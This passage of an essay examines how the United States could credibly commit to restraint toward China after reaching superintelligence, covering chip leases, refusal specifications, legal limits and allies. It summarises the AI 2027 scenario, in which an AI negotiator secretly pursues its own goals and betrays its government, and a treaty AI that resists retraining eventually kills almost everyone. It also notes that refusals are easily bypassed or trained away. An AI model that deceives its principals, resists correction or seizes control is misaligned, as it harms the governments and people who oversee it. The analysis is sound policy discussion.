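This is an ingenious idea, but chips lose value quickly, so the United States would have to keep sending new ones. A government planning to break its promise could also build more chips at home. If the agreement set a date for returning the chips, China would be safe only until then.

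A penalty could also take effect automatically. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, although Russia and China rejected the result. Patell and Guest consider a military version, in which American data centers would lose power if sensors detected an American first strike. A false alarm would disable part of the country's defenses. A state with superintelligence might well be able to disable such a switch on its own territory, whereas Iran couldn't stop the Security Council.

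### Limits inside the AI systems

AI companies write specifications for how their models should behave, then train the models to follow them. Delaney suggests that American specifications could forbid AI from helping to overthrow foreign governments and require it to block attempts to build any successor that lacks this rule. If this worked, the AI that an American president would need to attack China would refuse to help.

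Building refusals into a model wouldn't work reliably at present. Users often get models to do things their makers have forbidden, and anyone who has a model's internal parameters can cheaply train the refusals away. Chinese inspectors would need to confirm that the public model was the one in use, and that no secret model existed. Even an AI that refused to plan an attack might contribute to physics or engineering that made one possible. Patell and Guest also warn that a rule nobody could remove might make a mistake, or an AI's bad intentions, impossible to correct. Special hardware could enforce some limits instead, but they cite an estimate that it might take several years to develop.

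An AI-enforced treaty is central to *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The scenario has two endings, one in which the leading American company keeps racing and one in which it slows down to make its AI safer. The two governments consider a deal twice in each:

| Ending | Date | Positions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | November 2027 | China's AI is three months behind | China offers large concessions for a pause, and the United States refuses |
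| Race | 2029 | Both countries have large stocks of new weapons | A treaty that the AI systems have designed to serve themselves |
| Slowdown | December 2027 | AI of similar ability, but the US project has five times the computing power | No deal, because neither government wants to appear to give in or trusts the verification |
| Slowdown | July 2028 | The US is ahead, and both countries are building robot armies | A treaty that a jointly designed AI enforces |

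In November 2027 the American lead prompts China to offer a deal, as the 2024 texts predict. But the company's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees. So a lead can make the leader less willing to deal even as it makes the rival more willing.

Two AI systems negotiate the treaty of July 2028. The American one is loyal to its government, while the Chinese one secretly wants resources for itself. The public terms give both countries almost everything they want. The private terms divide the resources of outer space by relative power, so the stronger American side gets most of them. The Chinese system would even let the United States overthrow the Chinese government in return for a few percent more of them.

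To enforce the treaty, the two systems design a third, called Consensus-1, whose first priority is to uphold it, even if Consensus-1 is later retrained or given other orders. Factories start making chips that can run only treaty-compliant AI, and both countries replace their old chips at the same pace, so that neither gains by stopping halfway. Once most chips on both sides run the new AI, a government that wanted to attack the other would first have to defeat its own AI systems.

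An AI-enforced treaty would solve the commitment problem, because the American lead would shape the terms but the United States couldn't use it to change them later. However, it only works if both governments know their AI systems' actual goals. In one ending, the Chinese government doesn't, and its own AI negotiator betrays it. In the race ending, neither government does, and Consensus-1 eventually kills almost everyone. The scenario is fiction, so it can't show that a treaty like this is possible, but it shows how much such a promise would depend on first solving the problem of controlling AI.

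### Laws and allies

Patell and Guest also consider ordinary legal measures. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, reduce the secrecy around weapons developed with AI, and demand earlier notice of covert operations. The United States could also adopt a formal policy against first strikes.

These steps would make it harder for a president to break a promise, but they would be difficult to draft. A 2014 bill covered combat operations by the armed forces lasting more than a week, but an AI-enabled attack might be over in an hour. Under existing law, a president can sometimes limit notice of a covert operation to eight members of Congress. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gains from it. Chinese leaders also know that American presidents withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile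 Treaty in 2002 and the Iran nuclear deal in 2018.

Allies could promise China that they would act against the United States if it broke the agreement. The Dutch company ASML makes all of the world's most advanced chipmaking machines, so the Netherlands could do real damage by cutting off supplies. But the Dutch rely on the United States for their defense and have limited sales to China under American pressure. The allies' promise would also lose value if superintelligence let the United States make the machines itself.

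### Restraint and resilience instead of threats

Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, includes promises that would be easier to check. The United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI programs, and the United States would avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggested it wanted to subjugate others. It would also gather better intelligence on Chinese AI, invest enough not to fall decisively behind, and make its society and data centers harder to damage.

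He argues that MAIM misapplies the lesson of the Cold War. Peace then depended on each side's ability to retaliate after being attacked, which made a first strike pointless. MAIM instead relies on a constant threat to strike first. He adds that a country that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked might be able to block the attack.

A promise not to attack data centers is more believable than one about how to use superintelligence, because each government can see whether the other has attacked and can respond at once. By the time a leader could break a promise about superintelligence, the weaker side may be unable to respond. But Mazarr's promises don't cover what would happen to China if the United States did get far ahead.

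He thinks this is unlikely to matter, because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, unevenly across fields, with years of delay before discoveries become products and weapons. If he is right, China would never face a single moment after which resistance was hopeless. But if a few months could be decisive, his assurances would not cover the main danger. He also accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough.

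His emphasis on early restraint also applies to the other remedies. Chinese leaders will judge any American promise partly by what Washington does with the smaller lead it already has. If Washington uses each new AI capability to press Beijing for concessions, they will have good evidence of how it would use a larger lead.
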